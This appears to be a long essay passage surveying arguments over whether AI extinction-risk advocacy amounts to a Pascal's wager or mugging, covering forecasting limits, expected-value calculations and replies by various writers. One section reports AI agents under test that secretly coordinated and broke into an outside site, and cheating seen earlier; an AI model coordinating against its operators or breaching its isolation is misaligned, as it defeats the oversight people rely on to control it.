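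Human extinction caused by AI is much further from anything that has happened before. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to judge whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the result would probably be a very low risk, but for today's technology rather than the future systems people are worried about.

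#### Theory

A good theory can take the place of past cases in estimating a probability. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a man that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has deduced that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Scientists can similarly estimate how often giant asteroids hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests.

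Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics of asteroids. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the physics. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

#### Judgement

The remaining basis for estimates is educated guessing. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. The two groups' estimates therefore differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet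 to make computers run faster.

The essay's most original argument is that a forecaster's good record gives us very little reason to trust their estimates of tiny probabilities. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The first is clearly better, yet on a wide mixture of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show this reliably under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

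The second rule, the Brier score, shows why. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A 1% forecast for something that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 0.0001, while a 50% forecast receives 0.25 whatever happens. The penalty for exaggerating rare dangers is hard to notice among the much larger penalties for ordinary uncertainty.

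Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such exaggeration is impossible to detect, which is too strong. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to a thousand events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. If the forecasts were right, about ten of the events would happen, but almost certainly none will. Someone who tested forecasters only on rare events would quickly notice the exaggeration. But the test would be relevant only if those events resembled AI extinction, so the difficulty about reference classes remains.

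#### Reasons to expect exaggeration

The essay also gives reasons to think that the guesses are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their time with others who agree. A high estimate can also show commitment to the cause. Finally, forecasters risk more by guessing too low than too high. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a 0% chance to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster should lean toward the high end of the range.

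This last point isn't really evidence of exaggeration. The scoring rule rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the average of the possibilities, which is close to the high end, as it was with Szabo's billion-dollar prize. That average is also the right figure to multiply by the number of lives at stake.

#### Where the wager comes in

Near the end of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the view that existential risk should always come first because extinction would prevent every future life, an almost unlimited loss. They compare this view to Pascal's wager and say that it "has taken a powerful hold of the AI safety community". This part of their complaint fits Bostrom's 2013 calculation well.

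Then they set future generations aside and say that a 1% risk to billions of people would still justify drastic policies, including spending far more on the problem and possibly stopping AI development. That is correct, but the argument then doesn't need Pascal's reasoning. A 1% risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 30 million. These are ordinary calculations that a health ministry might make, and the only question is whether to believe the percentages.

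Remarks by Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this would matter even at much lower probabilities. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor joked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. A risk a thousand times lower, 0.015%, would still mean 1.2 million expected deaths.

### Replies to the essay

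Some replies missed the argument. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, said the authors misunderstood the basics of Bayesian reasoning. But the authors had largely agreed with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They objected to these particular estimates and to governments relying on them.

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, defended forecasting more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. A summary of it on the Effective Altruism Forum says that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who keeps getting AI progress right. This is a good argument for forecasting milestones, such as when AI will pass a certain test, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of that kind. It doesn't help much with forecasting extinction,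 because nobody will ever have a track record of predicting it.

Aryeh Englander made a shorter objection that is harder to answer, in the comments on the essay at the AI Snake Oil blog. The essay had said that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked what justified confidence in that claim if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, but thought those policies should also be good on balance if the danger is high.

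The authors partly answer this by saying that the burden of proof isn't equal. In a footnote, they say that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, including by showing that they aren't too high. This explains why they treat the two sides differently, but it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would make things worse, which they promised to defend in a later essay.

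Another reader pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of its effect, which a single probability of doom doesn't provide. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A forecaster might give a low probability of doom because she expects strict laws, so it would be a mistake to cite her forecast as a reason not to pass them.

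Events have also weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that little evidence could change anyone's mind about the risk. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes evidence that did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate for the evaluation group METR, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped, but she found that 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that 700 had worked together on the attack. She thought this was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

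People now have evidence that AI systems can coordinate against their operators' wishes, whereas in 2013 Yudkowsky's critics could fairly say that no experiment bore on the question. But there is still no agreed way to get from an incident like this to a probability of extinction, so people have to guess how far that goes. The essay's main objection therefore still holds, in a weaker form.

### The alarm of September 2026

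In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 169 million views within a week. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

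The famous 10% figure came from Hubinger, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable". Coxon had said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and herceiling date and Hubinger's estimate were soon conflated. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) applied the figure to a date about six years before Hubinger's ten-year period ends, and its summary put humanity's chance of reaching 2030 at almost 90%.

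This mistake supports Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier warning that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. "More than 10% within ten years" and "10% by 2030" are quite different forecasts, and someone with a real method for estimating the risk would treat them that way, but they had the same effect in the news.

The tiny-probability version of the charge doesn't fit this episode. Neither man asked anyone to act on a remote possibility, and a one-in-ten risk to everyone alive is large enough to justify action without counting future generations.

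#### What the sceptics said

Many sceptics attacked the probability estimates themselves. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) wrote that such estimates have no reference class or base rate behind them and called them "vibes with a percent sign". Duncan, a software engineer, was more worried about criminals using AI to attack power and water systems, some of which run on unencrypted protocols from the 1970s.

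Duncan also put extinction by AI "in the same bucket as a planet-killing asteroid", meaning that it would be catastrophic but is too improbable to organise policy around. Scientists have the data and physics to show that giant impacts are rare, but by Duncan's own account, forecasters of AI extinction have nothing to calibrate against. He therefore has no better basis for calling the risk low than Hubinger has for calling it high.

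Duncan was more persuasive about what the advocates' record shows. AI has become much more powerful, as they predicted, and he admitted that this makes them look prescient. But in 1995 many people correctly predicted that the internet would be enormous, and some of them also thought it would bring a golden age of democratic debate.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, combines the same two complaints. In a message published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that people worried about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then keep adding doubtful ones. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the resulting scenarios preposterous. Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) mocked Alexander for putting the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, noting that this was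 higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the next Republican presidential nomination. Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

Rubio's odds came from a betting market, where people lose money if they are wrong. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so Alexander's number has no such test. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) instead answered Pinker by arguing that each generation of GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that there is no good reason to expect this trend to stop just below human ability. He added that Pinker had repeatedly doubted that AI would get much better and had been wrong each time.

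Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange about whether machines will surpass us. The trend is good evidence against dismissing powerful AI as fantasy. But it doesn't show how likely such machines are to kill us, so a figure like one in four still depends on judgement.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, thought the problem began before anyone chose a number. Risk analysts often multiply the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. Benthall noticed that the warnings describe the exposure in detail, including every life that could exist until the sun burns out, but hardly define the hazard or the vulnerability. If the danger is that AI will help someone design a virus, the hazard is the virus, and biologists know more about it than AI researchers do. He also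 wondered which outcomes counted as "similarly bad" to extinction.

This objection applies to the survey that Alexander cites, which asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Two researchers could both answer 10% while imagining different futures. Advocates can reply that a very capable AI might find any of several routes, so nobody needs to know which one it will take. That may be true, but an estimate without a specified route is harder for an outsider to check.

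Other sceptics weren't arguing about the evidence for a probability. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, didn't expect AI to cause extinction even if nobody slowed down, and was more concerned about a few American companies controlling it. Ball said the real answer to the warnings concerned their framing, not their numbers. In his view, the AI industry had taught the public to see its products as too brilliant for anyone else to understand.

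#### Who wants the wallet?

Ball's complaint again concerns the mugger's motive, which Matthews had raised in 2015. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, LaBossiere (2026) lists ways AI companies could profit from predicting disaster. New regulations might keep out smaller competitors, talk of extinction might distract people from existing harms, and customers might assume that a product powerful enough to kill everyone is worth buying.

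Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. He mentions that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013. Amodei had also joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't settle whether companies now benefit from it, since people can be both sincere and self-interested.

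LaBossiere didn't think the motive settled the matter. He thought the companies should be treated like a neighbour who says the project in his house might blow up the whole street. If the neighbour is right, someone should stop him. If he sincerely believes it but is mistaken, they should still stop him unless they know he is mistaken. This conclusion about policy doesn't depend on any estimate of the risk, so the version of the charge about ungrounded numbers doesn't apply to it.

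### Pascal's name without the accusation

Not everyone who mentioned Pascal in connection with AI was accusing advocates of a fallacy. In 2026, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow published *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* on his Tumblr blog, mostlysignssomeportents, offering a bargain to people who fear AI. He wrote that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so, and he called the worry "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He dismissed the danger because of what he believes about the technology. That position is close to the tiny-probability version of the charge, and it has become harder to defend as the systems have improved.

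Moody's article appeared on the technology site Techdirt, which labels each story with a joke department, in this case "from the Pascal's-AI-wager dept". Moody objects to calling AI agents "rogue", but he treats the incidents as serious and reports researchers' calls to slow down. In that context, the wager seems more like a reason for caution than a criticism of it. The label is too short to be sure, so it should not count as an example of the charge.

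### "It isn't Pascalian"

Advocates usually answer the charge by saying that their probabilities aren't small. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* says that the comparison mischaracterises advocates, who think disaster is plausible and perhaps likely. It adds that critics with a good reason to think AI catastrophe extremely improbable should present that reason instead of invoking Pascal's mugging. This is sound advice for critics whose charge is that the probability is tiny.

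Ozy Brennan gives the same answer in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. While preparing an article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. No one said that the chance was only one in a sextillion but still mattered because so many future lives were at stake. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, which is still an ordinary number. About one person in a hundred speaks Korean as a first language, and people can reason about that without a special theory.

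These answers are good evidence of what advocates believe but much weaker evidence about AI, because Brennan asked people who had chosen to work on preventing the disaster. Brennan recognised this, and warned that when everyone around you says 99%, 50% starts to seem moderate.

The two sides often misunderstand each other here. A sceptic who says "Pascalian" may have no view about whether the risk is large. She objects to basing a demand on a story, without the sort of track record that would normally support a new law. To her, an estimate of 10% is another example of the problem. Naming famous scientists who agree doesn't help much either, since she will ask how they know. Evidence about how AI systems behave, such as METR's investigation, would impress her more.

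Brennan has a second argument that does respond to her. The inventors of a new battery or malaria vaccine would find it absurd to be asked whether it might kill everyone on Earth. Brennan thinks that when the people building a technology say it might, their uncertainty is itself a reason for strict regulation. Governments that waited for certainty about climate change and acid rain waited too long.

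The environmental examples support Brennan less than they seem to. Brennan also mentions the hole in the ozone layer, but chemists had worked out how CFCs destroy ozone before governments restricted them, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that kind of theory is missing for AI. The contrast with ordinary inventions is stronger because it doesn't depend on a particular estimate, only on the risk being high enough that the builders can't rule it out.

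Brennan therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who has to provide the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want it from anyone who proposes to restrict a technology, while Brennan wants it from anyone who proposes to build one that might kill everybody. More accurate forecasts would help both sides but wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about what to do while the forecasts are poor.

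A reader who works in AI safety raised the small-difference version of the charge in a comment on Brennan's essay. A high overall risk doesn't answer that version, as Thornley also argues. Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million expected lives, but he was describing what mathematicians might achieve together.

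## Does a high risk of catastrophe defeat the charge?

A high risk defeats the tiny-probability version of the charge but not the small-difference version. Someone can believe that AI has an even chance of killing everyone and still have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it. To answer both versions, an advocate also has to say how much one person can do. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that each dollar's share of a large effort is bound to be small. From 2015 others tried to estimate that share and compared it with the odds that voters, pilots and scientists accept.

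### Long odds in ordinary work

In December 2015, four months after Matthews's article, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked critics to stop dismissing AI safety research as a Pascal's mugging. He said that most people in the field thought their chance of affecting the outcome was low but real. One extra malaria researcher probably won't make a cure arrive sooner either, and people who do basic science or campaign for outsider candidates usually have poor odds of a breakthrough. Wiblin thought all of these could be reasonable to try.

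He gave an example of what a researcher might believe:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone creates superintelligence within 100 years | 10% |
| People can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier | 30% |
| Five people who spend their careers on it raise that 30% by a hundredth of itself | 0.3 percentage points |
| The team's chance of making the difference | 0.03% |
| Each member's share | 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000 |

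Five people would have increased the effort then going into the problem by about 20%, so Wiblin was assuming that this much extra work improves the odds of success by only 1% of their previous level. The calculation doesn't use the number of future lives. Even if he was too optimistic by a factor of a thousand, each researcher would have a chance of about 1 in 17 million.

Wiblin didn't mind people rejecting his figures, or arguing that early work might do harm or that it would be better to wait. He wanted them to support these objections with evidence instead of calling the case a Pascal's mugging. He admitted that the problem might turn out to be imaginary, easy or nearly impossible, and that an extra researcher would then hardly matter. But the outcome might also be close enough for an extra researcher to change it, and he thought too few people had worked on the problem for anyone to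 rule that out.

One reader objected that the label is a valid answer to the argument most people hear, which is Bostrom's calculation with astronomical numbers of future lives. The New Yorker had just repeated it in a profile of him. Wiblin called that calculation a fallback against someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail, and said advocates should argue that it can succeed. The reader replied that any group can lead with one argument and then complain that critics have ignored the others. That is a fair defence of people who were answering Bostrom, but to answer a researcher who claims a 1 in 17,000 chance, they would have to say why the estimate is wrong. They could reasonably start with the inputs, which Wiblin had made up as an illustration.

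### What a vote is worth

Wiblin had already compared existential risk work with elections in a 2012 post on Overcoming Bias. He put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone say that such odds rule out volunteering on principle. He guessed that a talented person who spent a lifetime working on a global catastrophic risk would have a chance only ten or a hundred times smaller.

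Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 presidential election. Using forecasts from the week before the election, they multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. One vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the national result in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and a 1 in 60 million chance on average across the country.

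In *Why vote?*, Gelman (2005) expresses the decision to vote as *U* = *pB* − *C*, where *p* is the chance of casting the decisive vote, *B* is the benefit if the better candidate wins and *C* is the cost of voting. Science News' *Counting how votes count* supposes that the better candidate would bring the US population $30 billion, or about $100 each. A voter in one of the closest states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the decisive vote, so the expected benefit is $3,000, which is a lot for the little effort voting takes. The voter's own share of that is only a thousandth of a cent. Voting can therefore make sense as a way to benefit other people, even though it makes little sense as a way to get richer.

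The expected benefit of a vote hardly depends on the size of the country. If an election affects *N* people by an average of *b* dollars each, and one vote has about a 1 in *N* chance of deciding it, the expected benefit is *N* × *b* ÷ *N*, or *b*. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that caring about other people can therefore make voting rational even in large elections. The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof, described in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), that the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak.

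People who ignored all chances below, say, 1 in a million would vote in a small city but not in a large country, though the expected benefit per vote is about the same. Wiblin noticed a similar problem in 2012. With a cut-off, a hundred people could each reject a project that they would accept as a group.

The comparison with voting is weaker as a defence of AI safety work in particular. A voter's odds of deciding an election can be estimated from polls and past results, but there is no similar evidence for an AI researcher's odds of preventing a catastrophe. Voting also takes about an hour, while AI safety work can take a whole career. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a blog post, uses a model its author calls "extremely naive and simple" to estimate that one more career in the field cuts existential risk by 49 in a million, or about 1 in 20,000. The model assumes that 350 people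 already work on the problem and that 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. That averages only 2 in a million per person, so most of the estimate comes from assuming that early recruits matter far more than later ones.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum accepted odds of about 50 in a million and still found them Pascalian. The reader wouldn't devote a lifetime to a religion on those odds, even with infinite bliss at stake, but had no such objection to voting, because it takes so little effort. Someone replied that people would gladly enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the average return was good. Most people would if a ticket cost a few dollars, but fewer would stake their only career on those odds.

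### From AI to the whole future

By 2018 the dispute had widened from AI to longtermism in general. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) imagined a mugger who asks for $5 to save an unimaginable number of people in another dimension, and a charity that asks for $5 to prevent human extinction. He asked whether anyone who refuses the mugger must also refuse the charity.

His first answer was to compare each request with another use of the money. A malaria net might save a child who grows up to discover travel between dimensions and rescue the same multitude. This story is absurd, but not clearly less likely than the mugger's, so the mugger has given no reason to pay him instead of buying nets. The charity does better on this test, because people who work on preventing extinction are more likely to prevent it than a child saved at random is.

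Kokotajlo didn't think this solved the deeper problem. If you keep listing less and less likely results of buying a malaria net, some good and some terrible, their values can grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The expected value then never settles, much as in de Blanc's theorems. That is a problem for everyone who maximises expected value, including people who donate to malaria charities.

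He argued that longtermist projects "shelter in the herd" of ordinary behavior, because most solutions that rule them out also rule out things sensible people do. For AI research, he relied on two models from the Oxford Prioritisation Project.

| Action | Approximate chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Joining MIRI as a researcher, to avert an existential catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million |
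| Wearing a seat belt on a 100-mile drive, to save your life | 1 in a million |
| Voting in a US presidential election, to decide it | 1 in 10 million |

A critic who puts MIRI's chance of success at 1 in 10²⁰ can still reject its work, but Kokotajlo thought this critic should call the researchers overconfident. If a friend buys a lottery ticket because she has badly miscalculated the odds, her mistake is in the calculation, not in how she makes decisions.

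Kokotajlo acknowledged a difference between seat belts and AI research. Over a billion such drives, belts save about a thousand people, so society can be confident of a return, whereas everyone shares a single outcome from AI. One of his readers suggested a test that takes account of this. If humanity spends $70 billion on existential risk over 20 years, it can fund ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has a 1 in 10 million chance of saving us, the whole sum has a good chance of working, but if each has a 1 in a trillion chance, the total chance is only about 1 in 100,000, and the reader would be much more sceptical.

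#### A pint for the mugger

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a present-day pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, but will lose its electricity unless somebody spends another £2. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

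Together these make a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance. Pascal has just read estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so buying the mugger a pint would save an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from something else, which reduces the expected saving to a tenth of a life. The mugger values that at 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint. The correct figure is 2,000 days, since the mugger counts 20,000 days in a life.

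The mugger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him for the rest of his life. If Pascal drives to one shop, he will pass an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might put some future leader in a reckless mood. He hopes the two dangers cancel out. The mugger says they are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so many lives at stake, the slightest difference decides where he should shop.

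In the second half of the dialogue, where nobody is lying or asking for money, Balfour criticises the method of calculation. It would justify AI research at a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of success, but it would also justify an elaborate theory of supermarkets. An advocate can reply that £2 would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk than spent on a pint. That reply shows that the pint is a bad buy, but not why anyone should let such a small chance decide what to do.

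Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, defines fanaticism as the view that, however small a chance is, some prize is large enough to make it better than a given modest benefit for certain. Rejecting this view also causes problems. If there is a limit on how much lives can count, saving some very large number of people for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any number, however much larger. Ignoring tiny probabilities requires a threshold, and the proposals differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day. The philosopher Bradley Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is low enough that Pascal would still have to buy the pint in Balfour's example. Some versions of this rule even rank one option above another that is at least as good whatever happens and sometimes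 better. Critics therefore can't dismiss small chances as obviously irrelevant, though advocates' reliance on expected value is also open to dispute.

### One in a million

In 2022 Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, tried to settle the practical question without a general theory. He had heard people say that working on a risk they put at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He thought this was a mistake, because people routinely guard against risks as small as one in a million and others consider this prudent.

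Lewis's main example was aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying. Airliners can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse failures in a simulator and hold a briefing before each flight on what to do if an engine stops during take-off. Lewis put the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure below one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped the briefing would probably cope with a failure anyway, so the briefing reduces the risk by even less than that. Still, people admire a careful pilot and don't call her a victim of Pascal's mugging.

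Lewis also mentioned engineers who inspect buildings and astronomers who look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation. The chance of such an asteroid hitting the Earth is perhaps 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. He allowed that society may spend too much on some of these precautions, but that would be because the costs outweigh the expected benefits, not because the chances are too small to consider.

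His examples don't justify acting on much smaller chances, and he didn't say they did. He thought 1 in 10 billion seemed "reasonably pascalian" and that different rules might apply at 1 in 10⁶⁰. Airlines also make millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million danger per flight leads to crashes, which investigators can study to find out which precautions work. AI safety has no such record of past catastrophes.

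Lewis also granted that risks too small to matter one at a time can add up, an objection Sotala's readers had raised in 2015. By his rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who did it every day for 60 years would have about a 16% chance of being seriously injured.

One commenter thought that a chance is Pascalian when it is both tiny and more or less invented, so that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If good astronomical data showed that a new tracking programme had a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, the commenter would accept the figure. Lewis preferred to lower a doubtful estimate and then use the result. On either approach, the small-difference version of the charge now depends on the ungrounded-number version, because a small chance is much less troubling when someone can show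 where it came from.

### God's coin

Thornley gave the most direct statement of the small-difference version in April 2026, though he rejects its conclusion. He was answering both those who say that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging and those who say that it can't be, because p(doom) is high.

Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You give him a "1 in a bajillion" chance of telling the truth, and he points out that the result will affect ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, since the chance of hell is 50%.

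Hardly anyone would pay. Thornley draws his argument from this reaction:

1. Whether an offer is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that accepting it changes the outcome.
2. That chance can be minute even when the disaster is likely, as it is in the alley.
3. A high p(doom) therefore answers the charge only if it also gives you a good chance of averting doom, and people who cite p(doom) usually leave that premise out.
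4. You do have a good enough chance, because the outcome is still open and you are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

The first three steps are convincing, but the fourth needs more support. Suppose each person in a chain of four has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next. The message then reaches the president once in 100 million attempts, and the president still has to do something that works. Billions of other people are about as well connected, and many of them want something different. One commenter made a better case by saying that lawmakers and their staff are fairly easy to meet and often already distrust the technology companies. Another asked Thornley for a number, which his post doesn't include.

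A third commenter pointed out that the stranger in the alley can only help or do nothing, whereas work on AI safety might make things worse. Many people in the field believe some of their colleagues' projects do. Thornley agreed that this risk has to count. If a career has a 3 in a million chance of averting catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing one, the net reduction in risk is only 1 in a million, and a small error in either estimate could turn it into an increase.

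#### Where a high risk does help

Thornley's story leaves out how the size of a risk can affect how much one person can reduce it. In the story, the stranger's powers don't depend on the odds on God's coin. But research might remove a certain fraction of whatever risk there is, and each donation would then remove more risk when the risk is higher.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill discuss the worry about tiny probabilities in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Kosonen uses their deliberately cautious estimate that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that spending a billion dollars would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. The first row below uses these figures. The other rows use higher risks with the same one-hundredth reduction.

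| Risk of catastrophe | Chance that $10,000 averts it | Expected lives saved among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 million | 400 |

Kosonen assumes that the same $10,000 would save 2.5 lives if it went to malaria nets. At a risk of 0.1%, a donor who counts only people alive today should therefore buy nets, and the case for AI safety depends on counting future generations. At 10%, even that donor should fund AI safety. So p(doom) does matter to donors, provided a billion dollars would remove the same hundredth of the risk at either level. But many people give very high estimates because they think the problem is extremely hard, and if they are right, a billion dollars would achieve less.

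### Whose chance counts?

Another of Thornley's readers thought he had misjudged what the argument was about. In the reader's experience, people who bring up a high p(doom) are usually debating what society or the US government should do, not what a single person's career would add. They are answering someone who thinks a government would be falling for a Pascal's mugging if it took strong action.

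Thornley said he had mostly met the argument in conversations with individuals who worried that they were being mugged into a career in AI safety. He thought the missing premise was far too doubtful in their case to leave unstated. But he accepted that if the risk is high, the world or the US government can probably do a lot about it. That seems to answer the small-difference version of the charge. A law that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and governments often act on worse odds. But governments would still need a reason to believe those two estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they lack one.

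The two questions are connected, because a society acts through individuals. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many defence systems could each try to stop it, at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody tries and the asteroid hits, though together they would very probably have stopped it. She concludes that anyone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities should first ask what everyone's efforts could achieve together. On her cautious figures, spending $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe, but spending a billion dollars has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

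This reasoning doesn't justify paying Bostrom's mugger. If a million people pay him, they have no better chance of a reward than one person does, because either he has magic powers or he hasn't. But more asteroid defences make it more likely that one of them stops the asteroid. AI safety research resembles the asteroid case if the problem is hard but soluble, so that extra work improves the odds. If the problem is practically impossible, as Wiblin allowed it might be, adding researchers is more like having more people pay the mugger.

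### Eight million lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers came to these questions reluctantly. In 2026 his colleague Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, and immediately announced he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, though he was not an expert and didn't know how worried he should be.

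He wrote in October that he had been avoiding the subject because of what he might have to do about it. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. Thornley questions this inference from a high risk to a personal duty, which depends on whether the effort would do any good.

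His calculation that a 0.1% cut in the risk would save over eight million expected lives addresses that point for mathematicians as a group. He must mean a cut of 0.1 percentage points, since eight million is about a thousandth of the world's population. Reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself, to 9.99%, would save about 800,000 expected lives.

The tiny-probability version of the charge doesn't fit this calculation, because a 1 in 1,000 chance is ordinary and Gowers counts only people who are already alive. The small-difference version doesn't have much force against it either. If a thousand mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction, which is Lewis's threshold, and would save an expected 8,000 lives.

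A sceptic would do better to ask where the 0.1% comes from. Gowers offered it as a supposition, and he reported that Tsimerman himself expects better mathematical theory to do far less, especially in the short term, than an international treaty to slow AI development. The calculation is therefore open to the version of the charge that objects to ungrounded numbers. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the mathematicians would still save an expected 8,000 lives, but that is only eight each on average, and some might do more good by donating part of their salaries for malaria nets.
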